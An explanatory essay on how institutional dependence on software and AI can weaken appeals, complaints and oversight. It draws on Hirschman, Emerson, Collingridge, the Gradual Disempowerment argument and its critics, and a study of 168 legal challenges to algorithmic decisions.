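# How technological dependence can weaken appeal, feedback and oversight

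## What are contestation and oversight, and when does a society depend on a technical system?

People correct the institutions they live under by complaining, appealing, suing, auditing, voting and leaving. Most of these methods developed around decisions made by officials and clerks. Governments and companies now make many of the same decisions with software, which filters job applicants, sorts benefit claims and flags suspected fraud. An institution may come to rely on such a system so heavily that it cannot easily inspect, replace or do without it. It then matters whether complaints, appeals and audits still correct mistakes or exist mainly as formalities. The problem is older than artificial intelligence (AI) and arises even with simple programs.

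In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a housing benefit. The agency's software compares her claim with payroll records, treats a one-off payment of back wages as regular income, and rejects the claim. The only reason given in her letter is that her income is above the limit.

She can complain to the agency or ask it to review its own decision. If that fails, she can go to an ombudsman (an independent official who investigates complaints against public bodies), a regulator or a court. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analyzed policy submissions and found that people who wanted a right to challenge algorithmic decisions mostly proposed these existing routes. Some favored internal review, because the body that runs a system is probably best placed to reverse its decisions. Others wanted an outside reviewer, for independence.

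What she can win depends on the type of review. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), drawing on administrative law, separates merits review from judicial review. In a merits review, the reviewer considers the facts, law and policy to decide whether the decision was right, so the woman could produce her payslips and show that the back wages were a single payment. In a judicial review, the court asks only whether the agency reached its decision lawfully. If she wins there, the agency might still refuse her again after following the proper procedure. She also needs standing, which means the decision must have affected her.

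Other people can act without her. A caseworker may check the software's output before the letter goes out, auditors may recalculate a sample of refusals, and a legislative committee may call the head of the agency to a hearing.

A *contestation channel* is a route by which an affected person can challenge a decision and have it changed. The woman's complaint, appeal and lawsuit are examples. The idea extends beyond benefits, and *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) counts even a challenge to an election result as a form of the right to contest. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest significant decisions that rely solely on automated processing. An *oversight channel* is a route by which someone other than the affected person checks a system and can require changes. The caseworker's check, the audit and the hearing are oversight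 channels if the people who carry them out can make the agency act.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes contestation from *recourse*. Recourse helps a person get a better decision next time, as when a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have got her an interview. Contestation aims to change a decision already made. Telling the benefit claimant how to bring her income under the limit would be recourse, and it would not correct the agency's mistake.

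The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to poor performance, *exit* (leaving) and *voice* (complaining in order to change it), and argued that how easy one is affects how much people use the other. The woman has only voice, because no other agency pays housing benefit. The agency, as a customer of its software supplier, may have both. It can press the supplier to repair the software, or it can buy a different product if it can manage the change.

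### Four steps from error to correction

Any channel requires four steps, whoever uses it. Someone notices an apparent error, someone reports it to a body that can act, that body judges whether it is an error, and someone corrects it.

| Step | The woman's appeal | An audit of the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | She compares the agency's income figure with her payslips | Auditors recalculate a sample of refusals |
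| Report | She files an appeal before the deadline | They send their findings to the agency and the legislature |
| Judge | A tribunal decides whether back wages count as regular income | The agency, or a minister above it, accepts or disputes the findings |
| Correct | The agency pays her | The agency changes the software and perhaps reopens old cases |

Definitions in the literature tend to cover part of this sequence. Huang and Grote define contestability as the provision of enough information for a person to demand that a decision be revoked, which covers the first two steps but not a ruling on the demand. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, asks for the last three, which are accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress. He also wants them because people are more likely to accept an authority as rightful if they can get a credible second look at its decisions,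 even when the decisions are accurate. For oversight, Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses three conditions of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An outside body must be able to observe conduct, demand a justification for it and impose consequences. An agency could meet all three conditions and still leave the woman unpaid, because it can be penalized without having to pay her.

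Each step depends on the one before it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sorts failed challenges into five types, ranging from unexplained decisions to successful challenges that bring no remedy. It makes the same point about its own sequence, that a failure at any stage blocks the challenge. In one example, the failure comes at the last stage, when a bureau admits an error but does not update the record.

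The channel therefore corrects a share *n × r × j × c* of all errors, where *n* is the share of errors that someone notices, *r* the share of those that someone reports, *j* the share of reported errors that the reviewer recognizes, and *c* the share of recognized errors that the institution puts right. In an invented example, the agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Half of them (500) realize that something is wrong, a fifth of those (100) appeal, the tribunal finds for 60 percent of the appellants (60), and the agency pays 90 percent of the winners (54). The channel corrects only 5.4 percent of the errors, even though at least a fifth of the cases that reach each step get through it.

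Two common statistics describe parts of this sequence. The *appeal rate* is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, and the *overturn rate* is the share of decided appeals that change the original decision in full or in part. If nobody else appealed, the overturn rate in the example would be 60 percent. Suppose the agency then shortens its letters, so that only 250 of the 1,000 people notice the mistake, and nothing else changes. The number of people who get their money falls from 54 to 27, but the overturn rate stays at 60 percent.

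Huang and Grote observe that in contestation the person subject to the decision has to detect the error, whereas developers and authorities have to show that a model is reliable overall. The woman knows her own income better than the agency does, but she knows much less about how the software arrived at its figure.

### One decision, or the rule behind it

If the woman wins, the agency pays her. But the software may keep treating back wages as regular income, in which case the next claimant with a late paycheck will get the same letter. Some channels can correct the rule that produced a case, but many correct only the case itself. Abiri asks for remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules".

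The gap between the two exists in any bureaucracy, but software widens it. A careless clerk's mistakes affect only the files she handles, while a faulty rule in a program affects every claim that fits it. Stewart notes that algorithms repeat identical decisions across thousands of cases. He sees some benefit in this, because repetition leaves patterns that investigators can test, and a numerical score with a fixed threshold usually allows a more exact test than a human judgment does. But a lawyer cannot cross-examine a program as she could an official, so only people with some access to the system or its outputs benefit.

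His account of a 2023 settlement shows why the pattern matters. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, accused iTutorGroup of using hiring software that screened out older applicants, and the company settled for $365,000. The Commission could make its case because it had examined the software's outputs across many applicants. A rejected applicant who could see only her own result would have had little evidence of discrimination. Some of the submissions in *Conceptualising Contestability* similarly called for class actions, in which many people sue together, because an AI system is more likely to affect someone as a member of a group and because a joint suit costs each person less.

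Correcting the rule does not automatically correct the cases already decided under it either. Auditors might persuade the agency to change how its software counts back wages from next month onward, but everyone wrongly refused last year would still be without the money unless the agency also reviewed its old files.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Overseers have to decide how they will learn of errors. The standard vocabulary for this comes from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), an article on how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. In *police-patrol* oversight, overseers search for faults. Magazinnik's summary in *Introduction to the American Political Process* describes this approach as centralized, active, direct and costly, with overseers reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings.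 In *fire-alarm* oversight, overseers wait for complaints. Congress enables citizens and interest groups to watch an agency themselves by giving them access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court, and by making it easier for them to act together.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer fire alarms, and that this preference is not a sign of neglect. Legislators want to be reelected, and alarms direct them to problems that their constituents care about and that they can claim credit for solving. Alarms also shift the work of monitoring onto other people. On this reasoning, an agency can be under close control even when Congress seems to be paying it no attention. Magazinnik cites an objection from the political scientist Rachel Potter, who sees agencies as active players that respond to the procedures imposed on them and can write rules to their own advantage.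 The benefit agency in the example drafts its own refusal letters, so it has some influence over how often people raise the alarm.

The two methods fail in different ways. A patrol can find an error that no victim has noticed, if it has money, skilled staff and access. An alarm requires little of the overseer, but it depends on members of the public completing the first two of the four steps. When people stop noticing errors or give up reporting them, a legislature that relies on alarms hears fewer complaints and may mistake this for good performance. Fire-alarm oversight is therefore closely tied to contestation, because the complaint that starts a claimant's case is often also what alerts the overseer.

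An inspectorate could use complaints to decide where to inspect. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for third-party audits of AI systems, cites an analysis of nursing homes in which investigated complaints predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. But the paper also reports biases in recent complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, although early complaints seem, if anything, to have come more from minority neighborhoods.

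Many regulators combine the methods. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had authorized more than 1,250 medical devices with AI components by early 2025, patrols by reviewing evidence before a device reaches the market. It also keeps a database of adverse events, which works largely as an alarm. Rost rates the FDA's accountability as strong, partly because the agency can order recalls and withdraw a device's authorization, which lets it complete the fourth step.

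### Use and dependence

*Technological dependence* is reliance on a technical system that would be costly or slow to replace or do without. A better test of dependence than the number of users is how long it would take, and how much it would cost, to restore an acceptable service by other means if the system stopped working tonight.

Two benefit agencies could run the same program but differ greatly in how much they depend on it. At the less dependent agency, staff still know how to calculate a claim, other programs can read the records, and the office spends one day a year paying claims by hand. This agency has a *fallback*, a tested way to keep the service running without the technical system. The other agency is dependent on the system. It let its experienced caseworkers go ten years ago and keeps its records in a format that only the supplier's software can open. It may have a contingency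 plan, but nobody has tested it, so the plan doesn't count as a fallback here.

A technical system can be widely used without creating much dependence, as risk scores in American criminal courts show. Courts in a number of states give judges a statistical estimate of the chance that a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS, a commercial product, is the most studied of these tools. According to Rost, each jurisdiction chooses among several competing tools, and some jurisdictions have restricted, modified or withdrawn theirs without serious technical difficulty because the underlying models are simple. Judges can also pass sentence without a score, as they did before the tools existed.

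Defendants have had great trouble contesting COMPAS scores because the company treats its method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, provided that the score came with written warnings about its limits and did not determine the sentence. In Rost's ratings, which are one analyst's judgments, the courts' ability to correct or drop the tools is adequate, but defendants' ability to challenge them is strained. Contestation can therefore be weak where dependence is low, and its weakness alone is not evidence that dependence caused it.

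We also have to specify who depends on what. The claimant depends on the agency for her rent, whatever the agency uses to process her claim. The agency may also depend on its software. If it does, and a tribunal or minister orders a change, the agency may be willing to comply but unable to.

### What counts as degradation

*Degradation* is a fall in a channel's ability to find and correct errors, even if the channel still exists in law. A channel can degrade without anyone deciding that it should, as refusal letters get shorter, the tribunal's backlog grows, and the last official who understood the calculation behind the decisions retires. When a legislature repeals a right of appeal, by contrast, it votes on a known date, and opponents know what they have lost.

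Degradation also differs from never having worked. Stewart counts a forum with unrealistic standards or no remedies as a failure even if it is formally available. That is a sound description of the forum at a given time, but it does not establish that the forum was ever better. Showing degradation requires an earlier point of comparison, and the choice of that point can decide the answer. Defendants never had a good way to challenge the inner workings of a COMPAS score, so that specific ability has not declined. However, they could appeal their sentences long before such scores existed, and one could reasonably ask whether those appeals have become harder to win now that part of the reasoning is a trade secret.

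A drop in the number of corrections isn't enough to show that a channel has degraded, either. Suppose the benefit agency improves its software and wrongly refuses 100 people a year instead of 1,000, while successful appeals fall from 54 to 6. The channel now corrects 6 percent of the errors, up from 5.4 percent, so it has not degraded. Conversely, appeals and payments can both rise while the channel degrades, because errors rise faster. Delay matters too. If an appeal that used to take six weeks now takes a year, the tribunal may reach the same ruling, but a claimant who lost her home in the eighth month gets much less from it.

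## Why might dependence weaken the means of correcting a system?

A benefit agency may have let its experienced caseworkers go and have records that open only in one supplier's software. It can still complain to that supplier about faults, but the supplier has less to fear from a complaint than it did when the agency could have gone elsewhere. Much of the theory about dependence and correction starts from situations like this. Most of it predates modern AI by decades, and not all of it reaches the same conclusion.

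### Complaints from people who could leave

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Albert Hirschman argued that complaining ("voice") works better when the person complaining can also leave ("exit"). A company that ignores a customer's complaint may lose her money if she has other choices, but it risks much less if she has nowhere else to go. She doesn't have to say she might leave, as long as both sides understand that she could.

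The political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder turned this reasoning into a formal game in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017). A government takes something from a citizen, for example by raising her taxes, and she can leave, protest or put up with it. The government gives back what it took only if her staying is worth more to it than what it took, and if she would lose less by leaving than by putting up with the loss. They give the example of the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 percent of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low, because the family could have moved its money abroad.

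The agency and its supplier could play the same game. In a hypothetical case, a fault costs the agency $300,000, the supplier could repair it for $50,000, and the contract earns the supplier $400,000. If the agency could switch to another product for $100,000, it would rather switch than live with the fault, so the supplier makes the repair to keep the contract. Ten years later, the fault and the complaints procedure are the same, but switching would cost $2 million. The agency would now rather live with the fault than switch, and a supplier that knows this can save $50,000 by not repairing it.

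Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, and he used this to explain part of the Nigerian railways' poor service. The shippers who cared most about delays moved their goods to trucks. The railway could fall back on public money, so the lost business did it little harm, and the customers most likely to have fought for better service were gone. In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, he added that the people who run a "lazy monopoly" may even want to give their most troublesome critics a way out. By this reasoning, dependence could strengthen correction. If lawyers, journalists and the relatives of legislators all have to use the same benefit software as everyone else, some influential people will object to its faults.

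*Taking Voice Seriously*, an article written for the book's fiftieth anniversary, combines the two predictions. Leaders respond when members can leave easily and also when members have no way out, but they respond less when leaving is too hard to be much of a threat but still possible for some. The argument about people with no way out is that they tend to join a protest when they expect others to join, and that a shock that hits everyone at once can change those expectations quickly. The article's example is a dictator considering raising water prices fivefold. His subjects cannot do without water or buy it elsewhere, so each has a reason to act and a reason to think that the neighbors will too. The ruler can also learn from protest where his policy has gone wrong. Clark, Golder and Golder leave this effect out, because the government in their game already knows everything relevant and the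 two sides only divide a fixed sum.

The article derives this pattern from reasoning and calls for experiments and observational studies to test it. The water example also depends on everyone seeing the new price in the same week, and many software errors are not visible to everyone at once. The benefit software that counts back wages as regular income refuses people one at a time, in separate letters, and each person may think the refusal is just her own bad luck. Captive users are therefore more likely to organize against an outage than against a hidden error.

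Researchers could test the two predictions against records from agencies that have become more dependent on their suppliers. If complaints per known fault and the speed of repair did not fall as switching became more expensive, exit would seem to matter less than Hirschman's main argument implies. If both fell even for faults every user could see, it would be hard to argue that captive users make up for the lost threat of exit by complaining more.

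### Power as the other side's dependence

In his 1962 article *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence grows with how much B wants something that A controls, and it shrinks as B finds other ways to get it. Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries.

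The agency's power over its supplier comes from the supplier's dependence on the agency. If the supplier earns most of its income from this contract, it may repair faults promptly even though the agency could not manage a week without the software, because each side could ruin the other. Faults are more likely to go uncorrected when the agency needs the supplier much more than the supplier needs the agency, as when the agency is one small customer among thousands.

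Emerson listed four ways for the weaker party to restore the balance. It can want the thing less, find another source, join forces with others in the same position, or make the stronger party more dependent on it, for example by giving it status. For the agency, these might mean simplifying its rules so that they need less software, keeping a second supplier, buying jointly with other agencies, or becoming a well-known customer whose praise helps the supplier sell. A fallback also helps, because an agency that can pay claims by hand for a month has a stronger position in negotiations even if it never does so.

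*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes a similar imbalance between governments and the few companies that build the most advanced AI models. Most countries cannot train such models themselves. A government that relies on one could lose access to the chips, the cloud computing or the model. It also takes on the developer's rules about what the model will and won't do, and these defaults have most effect where officials lack the skill to change them. The draft discusses a counterweight that fits Emerson's second remedy. Governments, alone or in groups, can run and adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download. But chip production remains concentrated, and commercial providers offer support and guarantees that the alternatives typically lack.

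Emerson's equation leaves open what the stronger party will do. A supplier with a captive customer may still fix a fault because its engineers take pride in their work, or because the contract penalizes delay. Dependence removes one reason to correct an error, which matters less when the other reasons are strong.

### Late knowledge and costly change

Correction can also fail when everyone involved is willing to make it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other technologies and habits have adapted to it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

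At the agency, a caseworker who spotted the back-wages fault in the second week could have had it fixed with a small change to the program. Six years later, the office that recovers overpayments relies on the same income figures, the housing department uses them to set rents, and thousands of closed cases depend on them. A tribunal may now see the error clearly, and a minister may want to correct it, but the last of the four steps has become much more expensive. Collingridge concluded that decision-makers should favor choices they could recognize as mistakes and reverse cheaply, even when another option looks better on present knowledge.

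The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a technology can become hard to displace without being the best one. In his 1989 article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adopters arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them have a natural preference for A and half for B. Each technology also becomes more useful with every earlier adopter, since more users bring more trained staff and more compatible products. An adopter who naturally prefers A gets a value of *a + r × n*<sub>A</sub> from it and *b + r × n*<sub>B</sub> from B. Here *a* is larger than *b*, *r* is the gain from each earlier adopter, and the two *n*s are the numbers of earlier adopters. She will choose B anyway once

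*n*<sub>B</sub> − *n*<sub>A</sub> > (*a* − *b*) / *r*.

If an adopter's natural preference for A is worth 10 and each earlier adopter adds 0.5 to a technology's value, she chooses B once it is more than 20 adopters ahead. From then on everyone chooses B, so its lead keeps growing. Arthur proved that one technology is certain to take over the market in this model, although nobody can predict which. A few chance choices early on can decide the winner, and the loser might have served everyone better if it had been developed as much.

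How often this happens outside the model is disputed. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis examined the most famous supposed case, the QWERTY keyboard, and found little good evidence that it was inferior to its rival. They have argued more broadly that if a better alternative is worth enough, someone can profit by organizing the switch.

An agency can be locked in to a product without being locked in to its errors. A supplier may repair faults faster in a program with ten thousand customers than in one with ten, because more people run into each fault and a single repair serves them all. Arthur's model is relevant to correction mainly when the remedy is to replace the product, or when the supplier refuses to change it. In those cases the agency needs an alternative, and there may be none because of choices other agencies made years earlier.

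### How fewer corrections can look like better decisions

Dependence can make a system's errors harder to correct, and it may also hide that this has happened. In an invented example, an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year with a technical system, and 5 percent of them are wrong. Of the people wronged, 20 percent appeal, and reviewers reverse 70 percent of the decisions they appeal. For simplicity, nobody else appeals. As the agency then comes to depend more heavily on the system, the appeal rate falls to 10 percent and the reversal rate to 35 percent.

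| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Appeals by people wronged | 1,000 (20%) | 500 (10%) |
| Corrections | 700 (70%) | 175 (35%) |
| Errors left standing | 4,300 | 4,825 |

Each of the theories above suggests why the rates might fall. Claimants may stop appealing when they hear that the agency cannot change its software anyway. Reviewers may have to take their facts from the same records that produced the decision, and some may lose the skill of working out a claim for themselves.

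If the agency measures its errors by counting successful appeals, its recorded error rate has fallen by 75 percent, from 0.7 percent of all decisions to 0.175 percent, while the true rate is still 5 percent. A manager could sincerely report that the system now makes a quarter as many errors, because a real improvement of that size would produce the same statistic. With a true error rate of 1.25 percent and the original appeal and reversal rates, the agency would have made 1,250 wrong decisions, received 250 appeals and recorded the same 175 corrections.

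The false improvement may then deepen the dependence that produced it. Ministers who see so few successful appeals have a reason to trust the system with other benefits, and the agency has a reason to cut its review staff and delay paying for a fallback. Each of these choices makes it harder to do without the system, and the appeal and reversal rates may fall again. If both halve a second time, the agency will record about 44 corrections a year, although 5,000 people will still be wronged.

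The process can level off or accelerate, depending on the size of each response. Suppose a 1 percent fall in recorded errors leads the agency to deepen its dependence by *x* percent, and each 1 percent increase in dependence lowers both the appeal rate and the reversal rate by *y* percent. Recorded errors depend on the product of those two rates, so they fall by about another 2*xy* percent in the next round. If 2*xy* is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and a small initial fall grows to about 1/(1 − 2*xy*) times its original size. At 2*xy* = 0.5, the total fall levels off at about twice the initial one. If 2*xy* is above 1, each round is larger than the last until something outside the loop interrupts it.

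The arithmetic does not establish whether real agencies are in this loop, and some may not be. Managers may not judge the system by its appeals. Newspapers may report on evicted tenants, or the cost of wrong payments may appear in the accounts. The agency could also measure errors directly. If independent staff redid 1,000 randomly chosen decisions from the original documents, they would find about 50 mistakes both before and after the change. Finding about 12 after the change would mean that the system had improved. An agency that does this every year and acts on the result can depend heavily on software without being misled by a drop in appeals.

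### When institutions need people less

The agency depends on its supplier, but governments and companies also depend on the public. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this dependence has protected people and that AI could end it. They say economies, cultures and states have served human interests fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems have also needed people to do the work, pay the taxes and go along with the rules, which gives even an autocrat some reason to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content. They think this need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

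They then suppose that AI gradually becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles. Competition pushes companies and states to adopt it, and those that don't become less competitive. A government funded by taxes on AI profits benefits less from its citizens' skills and risks less by angering them. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and officials can apply harsh rules leniently, but automating their work removes these checks. Elections and oversight boards may continue but have less effect on what happens, which is degradation in the sense used here. None of this requires an AI system to seek power or disobey its designers.

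Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy part of society to correct an unhealthy one can simply shift the burden to the healthy part. If AI takes most jobs, for example, a government could tax the owners of AI and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. In Emerson's terms, the state would gain power over its citizens as they lost power over it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such changes could reinforce one another until people permanently lost the ability to direct their societies, and might end in human extinction.

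The steps of this argument do not all have the same support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Institutions have served people partly because they needed them | Historical work on taxes, war and schooling; comparisons with oil-rich states, which scholars dispute |
| AI can replace people in most of the roles that gave them influence | Automation of particular tasks; replacement across most roles is a forecast |
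| Institutions that need people less will respond to them less | Oil-rich states as an analogy; no society yet runs mainly on AI labor |
| The economy, culture and the state will weaken each other instead of acting as checks | Some historical cases, such as tobacco companies' influence on policy and public attitudes; other cases in which checks worked |
| The loss will be permanent | Reasoning only |

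Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the same case in *Position*, a version for a machine-learning conference. It is a position paper, meaning that it argues for a view. By their own figures, the premise about replacement was still far from being met when they wrote. Labor's share of US national income had stayed near 60 percent for over a century, and consumer spending made up about 70 percent of the economy.

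The argument relies heavily on a comparison with oil-rich states. Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government is funded largely by income such as oil revenue instead of broad taxation. Kulveit and colleagues cite research finding that such governments are more independent of their citizens, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite the political scientist Michael Ross, whose 2001 study linked oil wealth to weaker democracy. However, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in their 2011 article *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not promote dictatorship. Norway had a working democracy before it found oil and kept it afterward. Many countries that would receive AI revenue already have courts, political parties and a free press, so Norway may be the closer comparison for them.

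Retired people are another difficulty for the argument. They do little paid work and most are too old to be soldiers, but politicians in many democracies take great care not to offend them because they vote. Voting can evidently give people influence even when they are not economically useful. A defender of the argument could answer that society still needs retired people's children and grandchildren, and that nobody has seen how long a government would respect the votes of a population it did not need at all.

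Others question whether ordinary people had much influence to begin with. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy issues in the United States between 1981 and 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organized interests, the citizens generally lost. If so, being needed as workers and taxpayers gave ordinary Americans less influence than *Gradual Disempowerment* implies. This could mean that AI has less to take away, and it could also mean that the means of correction were already weak when AI arrived and so less able to resist it. Kulveit and colleagues do say they are not claiming that institutions satisfy people completely.

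*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a loop in which institutions hand decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow, people get out of practice at contesting those decisions and lose the ability, and handing over more then looks sensible. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if institutions protect ways to contest decisions and reserve attention for high-impact problems. These figures are not a forecast. They illustrate how such a loop might behave in a hypothetical future with AI more capable than today's, and Sahoo did not estimate them from the record of any real institution.

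### Slow adoption and better ways to complain

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the premise that AI will replace people so widely. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing new AI methods from building useful products and from adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organizations have to change their jobs, rules and habits, as factories did over the decades they took to make good use of electricity. Safety requirements slow it further where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do, monitoring them and keeping them under control. Institutions would then still need people, but for different tasks.

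Narayanan and Kapoor take harms such as concentration of power and democratic backsliding seriously, and they want policy to build *resilience*, the capacity to absorb damage and recover from it. Their disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is narrower than the titles suggest. Slow adoption does not by itself answer an argument about gradual change. It helps if institutions use the time to find problems and adjust, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But Collingridge's dilemma can also unfold slowly. The benefit agency took ten years to lose the staff who could do its work by hand, and nobody in that time faced a decision that looked like giving up control.

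How much influence people keep also depends on what their supervisory work lets them do. An official who can halt a batch of refusals and refer the fault to the supplier still has some of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose. An official who approves several hundred results an hour under a quota has very little, though an employment survey would count both as people who supervise AI.

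Technology has also made complaining easier. In 2007 the British charity mySociety launched FixMyStreet, a website where people mark a pothole or a broken streetlight on a map. The site sends the report to the responsible council and publishes it, so neighbors can see that others are affected too. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe consultation platforms where people vote on short statements, while software maps the groups of opinion and identifies points on which they agree. Tools like these could give claimants who receive separate refusal letters the shared knowledge they lack.

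The response to the complaint is less certain. Tiago Peixoto and Jonathan Fox reviewed 23 digital platforms for citizen feedback on public services in their 2016 paper *When Does ICT-Enabled Citizen Voice Lead to Government Responsiveness?* They found that the platforms had helped officials who already wanted to respond, but most had not made unwilling officials more willing. Easier reporting can still compensate for weaker review up to a point. In the invented example, if the reversal rate fell to 35 percent, an appeal rate of 40 percent would keep corrections at 700 a year, but twice as many people would have to appeal.

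Future evidence could weaken either side of the larger dispute. Several governments might come to draw most of their revenue from AI profits while most of their citizens no longer earn a wage. If those governments still lost elections, obeyed court orders and corrected wrong decisions as often as before, that would be strong evidence against the claim that responsiveness depends on needing people. Narayanan and Kapoor's position would be weakened if, within a few years, hospitals, courts and benefit agencies removed the staff who could stop or override their systems, and regulators and customers let them. The number of people employed alongside AI would not settle the question, because people can work alongside a system without being able to change it.

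## Can people successfully challenge automated decisions?

People who challenge automated decisions often win, at least in the available records. Most of the resolved legal cases in the largest collection discussed here ended in the challenger's favor, and American health insurers reverse most of the denials that patients appeal. But these records leave out people who never complain, so many mistakes can go uncorrected even when most challenges succeed.

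### Five ways for a challenge to fail

The five types of failed challenge that Stewart distinguishes differ in what the person still lacks.

| Type of failure | Example | Stewart's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | A company rejects an application and gives no reason | A duty to explain |
| Explanation without evidence | A lender cites "insufficient credit history", but the applicant cannot check its data or compare herself with similar applicants | Access to evidence |
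| Evidence without a forum | A platform removes a post and gives the time of removal, but has no appeal process | A compulsory appeal process |
| Forum without standards | A platform accepts appeals, but its reviewers follow no published standards or earlier rulings | Published standards and precedents |
| Standards without remedies | A credit bureau admits an error but leaves the record as it was | A duty to correct |

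He argues that most law and research deals only with opacity. The housing-benefit case shows why that may not be enough. The woman's letter gives a reason, and a better explanation could tell her how far above the limit her income supposedly is. But to win, she needs the payroll figures the software used, so she can point to the month in which it counted her back wages as regular income.

Stewart says people can use such evidence to check whether the system read their data correctly, compare their treatment with that of similar people, and test whether different data would have changed the result. The woman needs only the first of these, because she is disputing a fact about herself. A job applicant who suspects age discrimination needs one of the other two, because the applicant's file may be accurate.

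### What 168 legal cases can tell us

To see how much evidence matters, Stewart collected 168 disputes from 2012 to 2025 over algorithmic decisions about jobs, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, public benefits, credit, insurance and online platforms. He found them in legal databases, regulators' enforcement actions, news investigations and advocacy groups' case lists. He counted a challenge as successful if it led to a favorable judgment, a court order, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000.

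Of the 168 disputes, 48 were ongoing. Among the 120 that had ended, challengers without access to evidence succeeded in 1 of 11, and those with access succeeded in 101 of 109. Access to evidence includes partial access, such as seeing the system's outputs without its inputs or logic.

The quality of the explanation seemed to make little difference. Among challengers with evidence, between 92 and 94 percent succeeded whether the organization had given them a detailed explanation, a vague one or none. Four challengers received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

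Stewart gives several reasons why his data cannot show that giving people evidence raises their chance of winning from 9 percent to 93 percent. Lawyers turn away clients whose claims they cannot prove, so many people without evidence never bring a case. Someone who obtains the evidence and finds nothing wrong may drop the matter, so the dispute never counts as a loss. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong, in which case the strength of the claim explains both the access to evidence and the win.

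Who brought the cases also complicates the comparison. Government agencies had evidence in every resolved case they brought. An agency can often compel a company to hand over records, and it can choose which companies to pursue. Some of the difference between the two groups therefore comes from comparing regulators with private individuals, and a new right of access would not give individuals a regulator's staff or powers.

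Stewart also did all the coding himself. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, he reached the same answer about access in 47 and about the outcome in 48. He therefore applied his rules consistently, but a second person might have applied them differently. His rule for borderline cases is especially troublesome. He recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalized applicants over 50, and no access if their claims stayed general. Specific claims are usually stronger than general ones, so the rule could put stronger cases in the group with access.

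Some of Stewart's codings are also questionable. He lists *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 Supreme Court case about terrorist content, as one with full access to evidence. The court ruled on whether the complaint stated a valid claim, before the plaintiffs could demand the company's internal records. Stewart also describes three disputes as lost despite access to evidence, but his case list codes all three as having no access.

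His totals vary as a result. One table has 1 success in 13 without access instead of 1 in 11, and a count of the case list gives 1 in 14 without access and 94 in 101 with it. The gap is wide on any of these counts. However, 17 of the 28 disputes without access were still unresolved, so the results for this smaller group could be quite different in a few years.

The one challenge that succeeded without access came in California in 2021, when the state's unemployment agency locked large numbers of people out of their benefits over suspected fraud. Public anger and pressure from legislators got the lockouts reversed. The lockouts happened at about the same time, which made the problem more visible than a single wrong refusal would be.

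A Houston case outside Stewart's collection complicates his account. According to *Designing for Contestation*, the city's school district used a statistical system to judge teachers' performance and, in some cases, to end their contracts. The private company behind the system treated its code and method as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union argued in court that they could not meaningfully challenge a score they had no way to check, and in 2017 the court accepted the argument. The challenge succeeded because the teachers lacked the evidence to check their scores. However, they relied on the constitutional right to due process, which binds public employers but not private companies.

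The Houston district made decisions about its staff using a method it was not free to disclose. An agency in that position can have a fair appeal procedure, with patient and honest reviewers, and still be unable to give an appellant the information she needs to challenge a decision.

### Nine percent of denials reversed

The numbers are much larger in health insurance than in the courts. Medicare is the US government's insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Private insurers run an alternative version called Medicare Advantage, which had 33 million members in 2024. Nearly all members need *prior authorization* for some kinds of care, meaning the insurer must approve the care before it will pay.

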